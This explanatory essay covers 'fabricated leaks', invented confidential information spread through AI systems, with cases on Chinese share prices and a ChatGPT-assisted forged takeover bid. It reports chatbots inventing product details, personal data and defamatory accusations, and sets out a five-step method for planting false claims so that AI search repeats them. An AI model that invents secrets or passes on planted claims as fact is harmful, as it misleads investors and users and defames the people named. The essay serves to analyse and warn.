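# Fabricated leaks from AI systems: invented confidential information and the harm it does

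## What a fabricated leak is and how AI systems come to produce one

A fabricated leak is an invented statement or document that passes for non-public information about a real organisation or person. For example, a user might ask a chatbot when a company will launch an unannounced product, and the chatbot might answer with a date, a price and a codename, none of which came from the company. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a passage with words that fit. It can therefore produce a plausible launch date even if nobody has chosen one. A user who believes the answer may put off a purchase, post the date on a forum or sell shares.

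In 2023, the technology journalist Avram Piltch asked two early chatbots, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, to choose between computer parts that no manufacturer had announced. His Tom's Hardware article, *Google and Bing AI Bots Hallucinate AMD 9950X3D, Nvidia RTX 5090 Ti*, reports that Bard priced an imaginary Nvidia graphics card at $2,499 and its imaginary AMD rival at $1,999, and said the Nvidia card was currently harder to find. Bard also gave the AMD card 16,384 CUDA cores, which only Nvidia's cards have. ChatGPT, asked the same kind of question, answered that its training data ended in 2021 and did not include the products, which Piltch called the correct response.

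### What counts as one

A fabricated leak is false information that appears to be non-public, as if only an insider or an insider's files could have supplied it, and that is plausible enough for someone to act on.

A fabricated leak often only implies that its information is non-public. A user who asks for an unannounced date knows that the company has not published it, so any firm answer suggests inside access. Bard's graphics cards fit less well, because the chatbot described them as already on sale. Whether an answer meets the condition also depends partly on what the reader knows. Someone who followed the industry might have taken the $2,499 figure for a leak, while a casual buyer would have taken it for an ordinary retail price.

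Security specialists have a narrower term, "hallucinated disclosure". NHI Mgmt Group, an industry group concerned with the credentials that machines use, defines it as a model's falsehood that people treat as a real exposure of something sensitive. In one of its examples, an assistant invents a database password format, and a helpdesk analyst logs it as a live secret and starts replacing it. The term covers only what a model invents, while "fabricated leak" also includes forgeries that people make with a model's help.

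A leak of real information is not a fabricated leak, though false details can circulate with it. When an intruder got into Rockstar Games' network and early footage of *Grand Theft Auto VI* came out, Snopes could cite the company's confirmation that the leak was real, but the name that circulated for the culprit was an old internet joke. In a more minor case, the gaming site Generación Xbox reported an apparent leak by a lead systems designer at CI Games, who seemed to have listed the unannounced release window of *Lords of the Fallen 2* on a professional profile. That report might have been wrong, but it rested on a person with access, whom readers could identify and the company could contradict.

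A rumour is passed on as uncertain and may well turn out to be true. Labelled speculation is guesswork presented as guesswork. When Piltch asked Bard about the iPhone 18, which was still several generations away, the answer began by noting that Apple had not released the phone and reasoned from earlier models that it would probably be faster than its rival. This part of the answer was labelled speculation. The table of "rumored specs" that followed is harder to classify, because "rumored" implies that the figures were already circulating but does not identify anyone who had spread them.

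Satirists write things that are deliberately false and expect their audience to notice, but satire can be hard to tell from forgery. Gamepressure's *8 million people were fooled* describes an AI-made clip of supposed *Grand Theft Auto VI* gameplay, which its maker posted under the caption "Extremely serious situation" and later called a social experiment and a joke. The eight million is presumably the number of views, not the number of people who believed the clip. For those who did believe it, the clip had the same effect as a leak, whatever its maker intended.

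Ordinary factual errors can do as much damage as fabricated leaks without involving a secret. CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations* recounts how a support chatbot at Anysphere, the company behind the coding assistant Cursor, invented a policy on device limits, and customers cancelled their subscriptions. The chatbot presented the policy as a public rule for customers, so this was not a fabricated leak.

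### Three routes from model to victim

**Model fabrication** requires no bad intent from anyone. A user asks about something secret, and the model, which has no information about it, gives a confident guess, partly because training tends to reward guessing. The user then acts on the guess or passes it on. Knostic, a firm that sells a product to address this problem, set up a mock company with real data files and asked a workplace assistant for an employee's personal details. The assistant searched the human-resources folder, found nothing, produced details anyway and withdrew them when the testers challenged it. This vendor's demonstration shows that an assistant can make up personal details after a search finds none, but not how often that happens.

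A single careless website can start a damaging remark spreading, and the person it harms may have had no direct contact with the chatbot. Gameranx reports that Daniel Ahmad traced a quotation from a supposed developer of the game *Phantom Blade Zero* to a site that uses generative AI to turn scraped news and rumours into articles. A Chinese media outlet then picked up the quotation. Ahmad said he was about 95% certain of where it first appeared, and acknowledged that someone on the team might really have said it.

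In a **forged leak**, a person uses an AI tool to make others believe something. The forger asks for a memo, a screenshot or a video, then presents it as leaked from inside an organisation to the people whose reaction matters, such as investors, reporters or fans. The model may have made no mistake, because it produced what the user asked for and the deception lies in the user presenting it as a leak.

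A **planted claim** starts with a person, who posts a falsehood online. A chatbot or an AI search tool then retrieves it and repeats it in an answer to the public. McGlynn, in *Google's terrible AI Overview thought GTA 6 has a twerk button*, describes one such campaign, which targeted Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary that appears above ordinary search results. Between July and September 2025 a YouTuber, Jeffrey Phillips, claimed across several social networks that the unreleased *Grand Theft Auto VI* would have a button for twerking. He began on Reddit, because Google's AI favours popular threads there, then added TikTok videos, mocked-up pictures of the controller and a song. When someone accused him of lying, he replied that a person at Rockstar had called him. That invented call turned the claim into a purported disclosure. Google's summary had been non-committal about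 the feature before he started. By the end it included his claim as a bullet point, with his own comments as a source. The campaign took him a couple of posts a day.

Pranksters did something similar to search engines in the 2000s. Fortune (2024) describes "Google bombing", in which people linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's biography on enough websites that the search engine associated the two. Google changed its algorithm in 2007 to stop this. A Google bomb only sent users to a page, where the joke was obvious. An AI system restates the planted claim in its own answer, and the reader may never look at the page it came from.

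Invented details can reach the public through a chatbot in the same way as planted claims, even when nobody meant to plant them. Fans of *The Duskbloods*, an unreleased game from the studio FromSoftware, amused one another by inventing its boss monsters and writing guides to beating them. Walker (2026), in *Want Tips For Duskbloods Bosses?*, describes asking Google which bosses were the hardest. Google's model Gemini named three, and when he pretended to be stuck on one, it gave him tactics for the second stage of the fight. FromSoftware had announced no bosses, and the only source for the answers was the fans' forum. Walker also recalls a deliberate test by the BBC's Thomas Germain, who wrote on his personal blog about an imaginary hot-dog-eating contest among technology journalists. Gemini and ChatGPT were repeating it within a day.

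MSPoweruser's *Google said some of those silly AI Overview results are fake* reports that Google's head of search, Liz Reid, blamed a run of absurd AI summaries in 2024 on nonsensical queries, satirical content and "data voids", which are subjects on which little good information exists. An unreleased product that its maker refuses to discuss is almost by definition a data void, because whatever anyone posts about it may be the whole public record.

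### Two senses of "attributed to AI"

People who blame such a falsehood on AI can mean either that an AI made the content or that people believed it because an AI gave it to them. The *Grand Theft Auto* clip fits only the first sense, since viewers who fell for it did so because they thought no AI had been involved. The twerking button fits only the second, since Phillips invented the feature and Google's summary made it more credible. Bard's graphics cards fit both.

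An AI summary can make a false claim believable, as shown by an error that didn't involve secrets. 404 Media's *Google AI Falsely Says YouTuber Visited Israel* reports that Google's AI summary falsely said the musician Benn Jordan had visited Israel, and that he then faced a backlash from people who took the supposed trip as a sign of his politics.

The difference affects which remedies work. A tool that detects AI-made video might have caught the gameplay clip, but it would not have caught Phillips, who wrote his own posts. Forged chatbot answers fit neither sense. Reid complained in 2024 that many of the embarrassing AI answers in circulation were faked screenshots.

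### What a model can know

A model can get facts from three sources: its training data, its system prompt, and any documents, search results or tool outputs it receives during a conversation.

Training data stops at a cutoff date. In *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gives cutoffs of January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and July 2025 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and warns that answers about later events may be inaccurate.

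The system prompt is the set of instructions that the developer places before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it also supplies current information, such as which products the company sells. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these prompts, quotes a passage from the one for Claude Opus 5. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Both events fall after the training cutoff, so the prompt describes them and adds that Claude knows about them "only from this notice". Without that notice or a search tool, the model could not tell whether the suspension had happened. A chatbot has no special access to information about the company that built it, beyond what that company has given it. Another published Anthropic prompt lists the company's products and then states that "Claude's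 product knowledge ends here".

AI models do sometimes receive confidential information. Anthropic says the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 includes private datasets and may include feedback, bug reports and other data that users have agreed to share. IBM's *Revealing confidential information risk for AI* lists training data, fine-tuning data (the smaller body of examples that adapts a finished model to a task) and the prompt as sources from which a model might reveal something confidential. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns about users who paste sensitive material into a chat, and about models connected to private data. System prompts are also partly secret. Anthropic publishes only one version of its core prompt, and Willison has had Claude describe whole blocks of instructions that do not appear in it. So a chatbot can disclose real confidential information, but only if it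 received that information by one of these routes, and it has not received a launch date that never left the company's own files.

Secrets are also unusual among the things a model cannot know, because some people do know them. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) tested models with 100 questions that have no correct answer, about nonexistent people, fictional diseases, future events and made-up citations. A launch date that a board settled last week does have a correct answer. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) allows for such cases. Of its 120 unknowable questions, 54 concern the present, including things that are merely hidden or covered, so a model cannot do well just by declining everything in the future tense. "When will it launch?" sounds like a question about the future, but the answer is often a decision that somebody has already made and not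 published.

One case from August 2026 has no clear explanation. The solo developer Klub Kofta Studio reported that Google's AI had produced the name of an unannounced character, Vantage Tripod, and that the name existed in digital form only in a private Google document. According to TechSpot, Google replied that it does not train its foundational models on private files, though its crawlers can index a publicly shared document if a link to it appears online. GamesRadar+'s *Google AI leaks "scarily accurate and very specific" game detail* reports that the developer had earlier drawn the creature in an online party game and that fans had worked out that a "Tripod Fish" was coming, which weakens the case for a breach. The AI could therefore have guessed "Tripod", but "Vantage" is harder to explain. Nobody has been able to reproduce the original answer, and later searches returned the name with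 the developer's own complaint as the source.

### Why the false part is believable

Fluent writing doesn't show that a model had access to confidential information. A model trained on thousands of press releases and specification sheets can write another for any company, with the right tone and plausible numbers, because the form of such documents is public even when their content is not. In June 2026, Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote in one of Techdirt's *hallucinations* stories that a news site had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts within two months.

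A fabricated leak does more harm when it includes correct details. In August 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as a man who had confessed to child abuse, and gave his phone number and home address. The crimes came from trials he had covered. Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, cite evidence that many users blindly trust fluent text that has no visible contradictions. A reader who checks such an answer will check the parts that are easy to look up, find them true, and then trust the invented part, which no outsider can look up. Research has concentrated on models that reveal true information, and Magnussen and Böhme found that none of the several widely cited surveys of privacy in language models they reviewed dealt with the accuracy of personal data.

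Asking a chatbot for its source does not establish that a leak is real, because a model can invent the source of a secret as readily as the secret itself. *When an AI Cannot Tell a Leak from a Hallucination*, a case study by an unnamed engineer, describes a service that mixed accurate facts about the engineer's career with what looked like passwords and server addresses. One model labelled several of these items real and named the files they supposedly came from. Another labelled them synthetic, and the service eventually retracted its claim about the files.

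The harm depends on who believed the invention and what they, or the organisation it concerned, lost as a result. McGlynn records no loss to anyone from the twerking button, whereas Anysphere lost paying customers over an invented policy that was not presented as confidential. The harm also depends on what the AI added. People forged memos long before language models existed, and a forger's AI tool may have made the fake easier to produce, more convincing, or neither.

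## Chatbot answers and Chinese share prices: iFlytek in 2023 and the DeepSeek rumours of 2025

When investors believe a fabricated leak, outsiders can measure the change in the share price. In two Chinese cases, in May 2023 and February 2025, prices moved sharply, companies issued denials and commentators blamed a chatbot. It is much harder to show how much of the movement the chatbot caused.

### The iFlytek article

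iFlytek is a speech-recognition and AI company listed in Shenzhen. On Wednesday 24 May 2023 an article spread online alleging that it illegally collected users' information for its AI research. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese artificial intelligence firm iFlytek blames chatbot-generated article*, the shares fell more than 9% in midday trading and closed down 4.26%, at 56.57 yuan. They had risen more than 70% since the start of the year.

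Retail investors were the first to link the article to the fall. In two inquiries on iFlytek's investor-relations website that day, they suggested that the article had caused the swing and had turned out to be AI-generated. The company agreed. It said that a dedicated committee oversees its handling of user privacy, and threatened legal action against anyone who fabricated information to stigmatise it. iFlytek was well placed to know whether the allegation was false, but it knew no more than anyone else about why strangers had sold its shares, and it had an obvious interest in blaming a fake article.

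iFlytek did not name the chatbot. Caixin's *Iflytek Stock Plunges After Chatbot Cries Foul* (2023) describes a viral screenshot with a logo that closely resembled the one for ERNIE Bot, the chatbot of the search company Baidu. iFlytek had launched a rival chatbot, SparkDesk, earlier that month. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI-Generated Fake Article Causes iFlytek Stock Crash and Sparks Legal Dispute* (2023), reports a public dispute between the two companies, but the summary is itself machine-written and puts the event in 2024. A logo in a screenshot is weak evidence of where a text came from, since anyone can edit a screenshot.

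The screenshot also showed the user's prompt, which Caixin translates as "write a warning of major risks for Iflytek." The user asked for a warning, not whether iFlytek had done anything wrong, and a model that follows such an instruction will supply risks whether or not it has any evidence of them. The result was a model fabrication if the user wanted an honest risk assessment and believed it, or a forged leak if the user wanted something damaging to post, but readers cannot tell which from the text alone.

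### Rumours of a stake in DeepSeek

The 2025 case involved many companies. DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, became famous that January for its V3 and R1 models. It was not listed, so investors bought shares in listed companies that seemed connected with it. TechCrunch's *DeepSeek triggered a wild, baseless rally for some Chinese stocks* (2025) traced the supposed connections to unverified lists circulating in China. On 27 January, Huajin Capital and Zhejiang Orient, both rumoured to be investors in DeepSeek, rose 10%, and Sublime China Information, a supposed partner, rose 20%. These were the largest daily gains the exchanges allowed for each company. Huajin and Sublime both denied any association with DeepSeek.

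The markets reopened on 5 February after the Lunar New Year break. That month, screenshots began to spread on investment platforms with claims that various companies held shares in DeepSeek, had made strategic investments in it or did business with it. By 21 February, twelve mainland-listed companies had denied working with DeepSeek, all within about a week, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Becomes Subject and Source of Market Misinformation* (2025). Caixin's explanation was that DeepSeek's own chatbot had absorbed false claims from the internet and was repeating them to users, who then spread them further.

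The answers were probably more convincing because they came from DeepSeek's own chatbot. A reader could easily assume, wrongly, that it had reliable information about who owned the company.

In their own filings, the companies denied false rumours about their ties to DeepSeek but disclosed real connections to it. In *股票交易异常波动公告* (2025), a notice of abnormal share-price movement dated 5 February, Merit Interactive (每日互动) denied holding any stake in DeepSeek or in an affiliated company, and denied having supplied DeepSeek with training data. It confirmed, however, that an important shareholder of the affiliate had once been a core member of Merit's founding team. Merit also said that it had adopted DeepSeek's models early and ran them on its own computers. QingCloud (青云科技), in a notice with the same title (2025), denied a direct or indirect stake but said that some of its products connected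 to DeepSeek's model, which it pointed out anyone can build on free of charge. By 11 February QingCloud was also denying any business cooperation and warning investors that it had made losses ever since it listed and that its shares stood at 28.3 times book value, against 3.32 for its industry.

### The planted-claim loop

The fullest account of how chatbot answers might have become part of a scheme comes from a commentary in the state newspaper *Economic Daily* by Li Hualin (2025), *莫让AI成为操纵市场的工具* ("Don't let AI become a tool for manipulating the market"). It describes a closed loop:

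1. Several accounts post the same false claim across investment platforms and share-trading forums, so that a chatbot will treat the posts as sources.
2. The chatbot takes up the claim and gives it as an answer.
3. The planters take a screenshot of the answer and post it as though it were independent confirmation.
4. Readers buy, and the price rises.
5. The planters, who already own the shares, sell at the high price.

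The third step is the reason to use a chatbot at all. Readers of a forum post about a secret stake can see that the claim comes from a stranger. A screenshot of a chatbot repeating the claim hides that origin, and usually leaves out the question and any links to sources. The screenshots can also feed the second step, because each new post that repeats the claim gives chatbots more material to find. Li adds that the model will tend to keep giving the same wrong answer unless someone publishes a correction that displaces the false material.

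The second step seems possible, since Jeffrey Phillips managed it alone with his twerking button. Some firms now sell influence over the sources that AI systems draw on, a service called generative engine optimisation (GEO). The OECD database's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026) records efforts by the China Advertising Association and the platform Xiaohongshu to set standards and act against AI-driven misinformation in this trade.

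The evidence that anyone organised the DeepSeek rumours is much weaker. Li attributes the finding to investors who traced the posts back to groups of accounts, but does not name the investors or the accounts. Nor does Li say how the investors distinguished a coordinated campaign from excited shareholders copying one another, which can look the same on a forum. The commentary also allows for a more innocent explanation, in which a model that lacks information reasons its way to a coherent but false answer. In that case, nobody needed to plant anything, and the screenshots came from people who asked a question and believed the reply.

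The last step has the least support, because proving it requires trading records. Caixin's *China Penalizes Social Media Influencer $12 Million for Stock Market Manipulation* (2026) gives an example of such proof. The securities regulator's Zhejiang bureau found that Jin Yongrong had bought shares through multiple brokerage accounts, promoted them to followers on the investment platform Xueqiu and then sold them. It fined Jin about 83 million yuan. The scheme ran from September 2024 to April 2025 and so overlapped with the DeepSeek rumours, but Caixin does not connect the two, and the scheme did not require a chatbot.

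Some people did sell into the rally. The brokerage uSMART counted more than 20 DeepSeek-themed companies whose large shareholders or executives had announced plans to reduce their holdings, and reported that two large shareholders in QingCloud had finished selling. The sellers gained from the high prices, but that doesn't show that they had planted anything, since a large shareholder has an ordinary reason to sell when a share doubles.

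Two journalists tested chatbots and got different results. On 21 February Caixin asked DeepSeek's chatbot whether certain companies were working with DeepSeek. It answered fairly consistently that this information had to come from official announcements, news reports or the companies themselves, which is close to what a careful model should say. Li asked an unnamed model whether a company had invested in DeepSeek and got a false answer. The two results don't contradict each other, because the journalists asked about different things and may have used different models. Caixin's test also doesn't show what DeepSeek's chatbot was telling users a week earlier, before a dozen companies had published denials that it could find.

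### Separating the rumour from the market

Economists who want to know whether a piece of news moved a share price use a method called an event study. They take the share's actual return on the day and subtract the return that they would have expected without the news. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The simplest estimate of the expected return is the return on a market index that day. A more careful estimate also uses the share's beta, which measures how strongly it responded to the index over the preceding months. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to fall 1.5% when the index falls 1%. The researcher then compares the abnormal return with the share's ordinary day-to-day variation, since an abnormal return of three percentage points is much more unusual for an electricity company than for a fashionable technology company.

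iFlytek's actual return on 24 May 2023 was −4.26%. Suppose the index fell 1% that day. With a beta of 1, the abnormal return would be −4.26 − (−1) = −3.26 percentage points. With a beta of 1.5, the expected return would be −1.5% and the abnormal return would shrink to −2.76 points. The index would have had to lose 4.26% to explain the whole fall with a beta of 1, and that would be a very bad day for a national market. So some of the fall was probably specific to iFlytek or its industry. But a share that has gained 70% in under five months is likely to be volatile. If its unexplained daily movements were typically around three points, an abnormal return of −3.26 points would be about as large as those on many days with no fake article.

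The price movement during the day is better evidence than the closing price. The shares fell more than 9% and then recovered more than half of that loss, roughly as one would expect if investors had sold on a false report and bought again as word spread that a chatbot had written it. To confirm this, a researcher would need to know, to the minute, when the article began to circulate and when the selling started.

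The share price barely recovered in the days after iFlytek disowned the article. The shares fell 4.26% to close at 56.57 yuan on the Wednesday, which implies that they had closed at about 59.09 yuan on the Tuesday. On the Friday, two days after iFlytek's denial, they closed at 56.63 yuan, still about 4% below Tuesday's close. If the article had been the only reason for the fall, the price should have recovered once investors learned that the claims were false. Perhaps some investors still worried about privacy, or perhaps part of the fall had nothing to do with the article; the closing prices are consistent with both.

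China's exchanges require a company to issue a notice when its closing gains exceed those of a benchmark index by a set amount over several days. That excess is a simple abnormal return, so the exchanges in effect run a crude event study every day. Merit's excess passed 30 percentage points over 23, 24 and 27 January. The company reported another excess of more than 30 points over 5 and 6 February, and one of more than 100 points over the seven trading days to 6 February.

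These figures rule out the general market as the explanation. Yicai's *DeepSeek's daily active users surpassed Doubao* (2025) puts the rise in the main Shanghai and Shenzhen indices on 10 February at a little over 0.5%, and the ChiNext index, which covers the Shenzhen board where Merit trades, rose 0.44%. Merit beat its benchmark by more than 30 percentage points over that day and the previous trading day. But a broad index is the wrong comparison for a share caught up in a craze, because nearly every share connected with DeepSeek was rising. The South China Morning Post described Merit's 20% surge after the holiday as part of a rally that also lifted Alibaba and took the value of the phone maker Xiaomi past HK$1 trillion.

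QingCloud's abnormal return depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. According to a Chinese newspaper's market report, *节后A股DeepSeek成“最靓的仔”* (2025), an index of DeepSeek-themed shares rose 29.77% in three trading days after the holiday, while QingCloud rose by its 20% limit on each of three consecutive days. Those three rises compound to a gain of 72.8% (1.2³ = 1.728). QingCloud's abnormal return was therefore about 43 percentage points against the themed index, but would be nearly 73 points against a broad market that barely moved.

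Neither number isolates the effect of a false claim about a stake. The larger one includes the general enthusiasm for anything linked to DeepSeek, while the smaller one may subtract too much, because the themed index contains other companies whose prices false rumours may have raised. Even the 43 points could reflect QingCloud's real use of DeepSeek's model. UCloud, another cloud-computing company, also rose 20% on each of three consecutive days, which suggests that buyers wanted something the two companies had in common. The daily limit makes the effect harder to measure. Both shares opened at the limit and stayed there, so their prices could not rise as far as buyers would have pushed them, and the rest of the reaction came on later days, when other news could also affect them.

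The denials offer another test, because if investors were buying Merit's shares in the belief that it owned part of DeepSeek, an official denial should have brought the price down. Merit published one on 5 February. Its shares beat the benchmark by more than 30 points over 5 and 6 February, and since they could rise by no more than 20% a day, they must have beaten it by roughly ten points or more on the day after the denial. They kept rising after a second notice, and Merit had to repeat the denial more fully on 19 February, after the shares had again beaten the benchmark by more than 30 points, this time over three days. QingCloud's shares also kept rising after its first denial.

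I think it more likely that most buyers did not much care about the stake than that they believed the rumour over the regulatory filing.

They wanted a share that would rise with the DeepSeek craze, and Merit's notice gave them some encouragement by confirming a personal link and an early use of the models. The filings fit this reading. Merit and QingCloud both blamed media outlets or trading platforms for labelling them "DeepSeek concept stocks", and neither mentioned a chatbot. Merit's first abnormal run also came in January, about four weeks before Caixin described the chatbot's part in the rumours.

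Other companies' shares did fall after a denial. Montnets (梦网科技) rose by the daily limit on eight consecutive trading days to 14 February, gaining more than 114%. According to uSMART, the company then said it had no business with DeepSeek, and its shares fell by the limit on two consecutive days, which cut the gain to 73%. But interest in DeepSeek-related shares was fading generally by then, so the falls, like the rises, are hard to attribute to a single cause.

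### Rumours with no known chatbot

Ordinary rumours moved prices by similar amounts. On 3 February 2026 an online rumour claimed that the AI chipmaker Cambricon had told a small private meeting to expect revenue of 20 billion yuan that year, when the market was hoping for 30 to 50 billion. The shares fell by as much as 14.4% in the morning, Zheng (2026) reports in *Cambricon Denies Rumor of Below-Expected Revenue Guidance After AI Chipmaker's Shares Tumble*. During the lunch break the company denied holding such a meeting or issuing such guidance. The shares closed down 9.2%.

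If Cambricon's denial was true, the rumour was a fabricated leak in the full sense, with an invented meeting, an invented disclosure and a precise number. Nobody has reported that an AI system had any part in it. Like iFlytek's, Cambricon's share price fell sharply in the first part of the day and partly recovered by the close, though its fall was larger. As with iFlytek, the rumour may not explain the whole fall, because Cambricon's quarterly profits had already begun to slip and some investors may have been looking for a reason to sell.

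A similar rumour spread during the DeepSeek craze. On 7 February 2025, reports circulated that Alibaba would pay $1 billion for a 10% stake in DeepSeek. TechNode (2025) reports that an Alibaba vice-president called the rumour false, and that later that evening Alibaba's US-listed shares rose more than 6% before the market opened. Here too, the price rose after the denial and there was a competing explanation, since Alibaba's cloud business had recently added DeepSeek's model to its services.

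These comparisons show that a false claim about a company can move its shares by 5% or 10% in a day without any help from AI, so the size of a price movement doesn't indicate whether a chatbot was involved. The chatbots may still have had an effect, because they might make such rumours easier to produce, more frequent or more believable. Measuring this would require comparing many rumours, some that reached investors as chatbot answers and some that did not, and there are far too few published cases.

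### What the regulators did

Chinese regulators acted before that question was settled. In March 2025, a few weeks after the DeepSeek rumours, Reuters' *China to crack down on stock market fake news* (2025) relayed state media reports that the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) would monitor false market information more closely and work with the police and the internet regulator. The reports described AI as a new tool for misleading investors. In May the internet regulator shut down more than a dozen social media accounts for spreading false financial information, giving illegal share tips and promoting cryptocurrency speculation, according to Alice Li's *China's internet watchdog cracks down on false financial claims*.

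A larger action followed on 19 December 2025, when the internet regulator and the CSRC announced penalties against a batch of accounts. Jiang (2025), in *China's top cyberspace regulator launches drive against capital market misinformation*, quotes the official release as saying that some had concocted "exclusive disclosures" and "inside information" with no factual basis. Quan and Jia (2025), in *China Targets AI-Generated Misinformation, Illegal Stock Tips in New Cleanup*, add that several accounts on Baidu's content platforms had used AI-written articles with sensational headlines to attack regulatory policy and stir up negative feeling among investors. The regulators treated invented secrets and AI-written articles as separate kinds of offence. The accounts accused of making up inside information were on WeChat and Weibo, and the published descriptions contain no claim that they used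 AI to do it.

Only 19 of the 701 cases the CSRC handled in 2025 concerned invented market stories, compared with 218 for insider trading and 85 for market manipulation, according to CCTV Finance (央视财经) in *证监会:对余某罚没10亿余元* (2026). The commission's summary, carried in GMT8 Press' *CSRC* (2026), mentions action against one financial influencer who had used AI to create false market information. None of these announcements names anyone as having planted the DeepSeek rumours.

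The most complete Chinese case concerns soda ash, an industrial chemical with a futures market. Deep News' *Individual Born in 1997 Fined Nearly 500,000 Yuan for Using AI* describes the decision that the securities regulator's Sichuan bureau published on 3 August 2026 against Sun Zheyuan, who ran an account on Baidu's publishing platform. The bureau found that on 28 November 2023 Sun posted four articles claiming that a boiler had failed at a producer in Inner Mongolia and that repairs would take at least six months. Two days later he posted thirteen more claiming that an earthquake had damaged the company's plant. All seventeen were false, and Sun had generated them with AI tools from unverified online rumours. He made 85,028.85 yuan trading soda ash futures during the same period. The bureau confiscated that profit and fined him 400,000 yuan under the law on futures and derivatives, which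 forbids disrupting the market by making up or spreading false information.

Unlike the DeepSeek story, this decision has a named person, dated articles and trading records, but it is less informative about prices. A day after each batch appeared, the seventeen articles had fewer than 9,000 reads in total, and Deep News gives no figure for any movement in the futures price. The bureau found that the articles had misled investors, some of whom had written to the company to ask whether the reports were true, and that Sun had traded while he was publishing them. These findings were enough for a penalty without proof that his profit came from the lies.

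## The forged takeover bid for Touchstone Exploration

Christopher Woolcott, a shareholder from south-east London, invented a £154 million takeover bid for Touchstone Exploration and tried to get a real company to publish the false news, whereas Sun Zheyuan published his false reports about soda ash himself. Touchstone is an oil and gas producer that operates in Trinidad and has its head office in Calgary. Its shares trade in Toronto and on AIM, London's market for smaller companies. Woolcott used ChatGPT to help with the paperwork. He pleaded guilty, so the main facts are much better established than those of the DeepSeek rumours.

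### The scheme

Between May and November 2024 Woolcott bought almost £70,000 of Touchstone shares in his own name and those of his wife and son, according to Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026). He then contacted the company as Simon Jones of Griffon Partners, a private equity firm that did not exist. He wrote from an AOL address and said malware had compromised his business account. He offered £154 million in cash, about twice Touchstone's market value.

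To persuade Touchstone that the buyer could pay, Woolcott sent a forged letter from the bank HSBC saying the buyer had £217 million in its account and a £100 million credit facility. He also sent a letter from Marcus Allen, an invented solicitor at a real law firm.

Touchstone's chief executive, Paul Baay, agreed to meet the bidder's representative at the May Fair Hotel in London. Woolcott went himself, posing as Greg Thomas and putting on a Boston accent. He said his client was skiing in Switzerland and pressed for the board to announce the bid. He had also joined a group of Touchstone investors on the chat platform Discord, where he intended to leak the news.

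Touchstone would have found such a leak awkward to deny, because part of it was true. Someone had offered £154 million, and the chief executive had met him. Cambricon could deny that its supposed private meeting had taken place, but Touchstone would have had to explain that it had received an approach and doubted that the bidder existed.

### What he stood to gain

Tech Times UK puts Woolcott's potential gain at around £70,000, since a bid at twice the share price could have doubled the value of his holding. That is close to an upper limit. After a company announces a bid, its shares usually trade below the offer price, because buyers allow for the chance that the deal will collapse. If the offer is double the old price, and the shares would return to the old price after a collapse, then:

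rise in value = value of the holding × perceived chance that the deal completes

With a holding worth £70,000 and a perceived chance of 60%, the rise is £42,000. But the holding may have been worth less than Woolcott paid for it, since his barrister said he was trying to recoup losses on Touchstone shares. If it had fallen to £50,000, the same bid would have lifted it to £80,000, only £10,000 more than he had spent. He would also have had to sell before anyone exposed the bidder.

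Other investors could have lost far more than Woolcott stood to gain. Touchstone's market value was about £77 million, half the forged offer. If the share price had doubled to match the offer, the company's value would have risen by £77 million, roughly 1,100 times Woolcott's best-case profit. Only people who bought during the rise would have lost money when the price fell back, but Woolcott could not control how many people bought.

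### What ChatGPT contributed

The prosecutor, Denis Barry, told the court that Woolcott had admitted to investigators from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial markets regulator, that he had been "using ChatGPT for document templates and guidance". He downloaded the logos himself, improvised the signatures, and printed and posted the letters. He also invented the bidder and its representatives, and posed as one of them in person.

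"Guidance" could mean help with the layout of a letter or advice on what a serious bidder sends to a target. The second would matter more, because it would have given an amateur some of a takeover professional's knowledge. The published accounts include neither Woolcott's prompts nor ChatGPT's answers, and nothing in them suggests that the model invented anything by itself. If he asked for a standard letter confirming a client's funds, the model did what it would do for an honest user.

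Some coverage made ChatGPT's role sound larger than that. The Swedish headline of Colliander (2026), *Lät ChatGPT fejka miljardbud*, says that Woolcott had ChatGPT fake the bid. The regulator's own announcement, the FCA's *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences relating to fake takeover*, mentions multiple false identities and forged documents but not ChatGPT.

### Why it failed

Baay thought the offer "too good to be true" because it was a cash bid at almost double the share price. Colliander reports that the company had noticed several warning signs before Baay went to the hotel. Better letters would not have removed the main problem, the high price, which Woolcott needed to make the scheme worth the trouble.

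The FCA opened a criminal investigation in March 2025. Its investigators used records of share transactions, phone records, receipts, CCTV footage and evidence from searches. They found that three phone numbers belonging to the fictitious people had all been used on one handset. A parking payment placed Woolcott's car near the stationer's shop in Blackheath from which he had posted the documents, and Baay later picked him out in an identification procedure. All of this evidence came from Woolcott's actions in the physical world or the share market, and it would have been just as useful if he had written every letter himself.

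Woolcott pleaded guilty at Westminster Magistrates' Court on 10 September 2026. On 10 November Southwark Crown Court sentenced him to two years in prison, suspended for two years, according to the FCA's *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026). He stays out of prison unless he offends again or breaks the court's conditions. He must also do 200 hours of unpaid work and pay just over £4,600 in costs.

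### How much the AI changed

AI probably made little difference to the scheme. Woolcott could have found model business letters with a search engine, and he did the parts that took nerve, such as the hotel meeting, himself. A similar fraud a year earlier reached investors, which Woolcott's never did, apparently without AI. In late 2023 Jonathan Larmore, an American property executive, issued a press release with a fake offer for a controlling stake in the office-rental company WeWork, which was close to bankruptcy. A court convicted Larmore of securities fraud and tender offer fraud and sentenced him to five years, according to Investment Executive's *Fake tender offer fraudster sentenced to five years in prison*. Colliander notes that Larmore made no money from the fraud.

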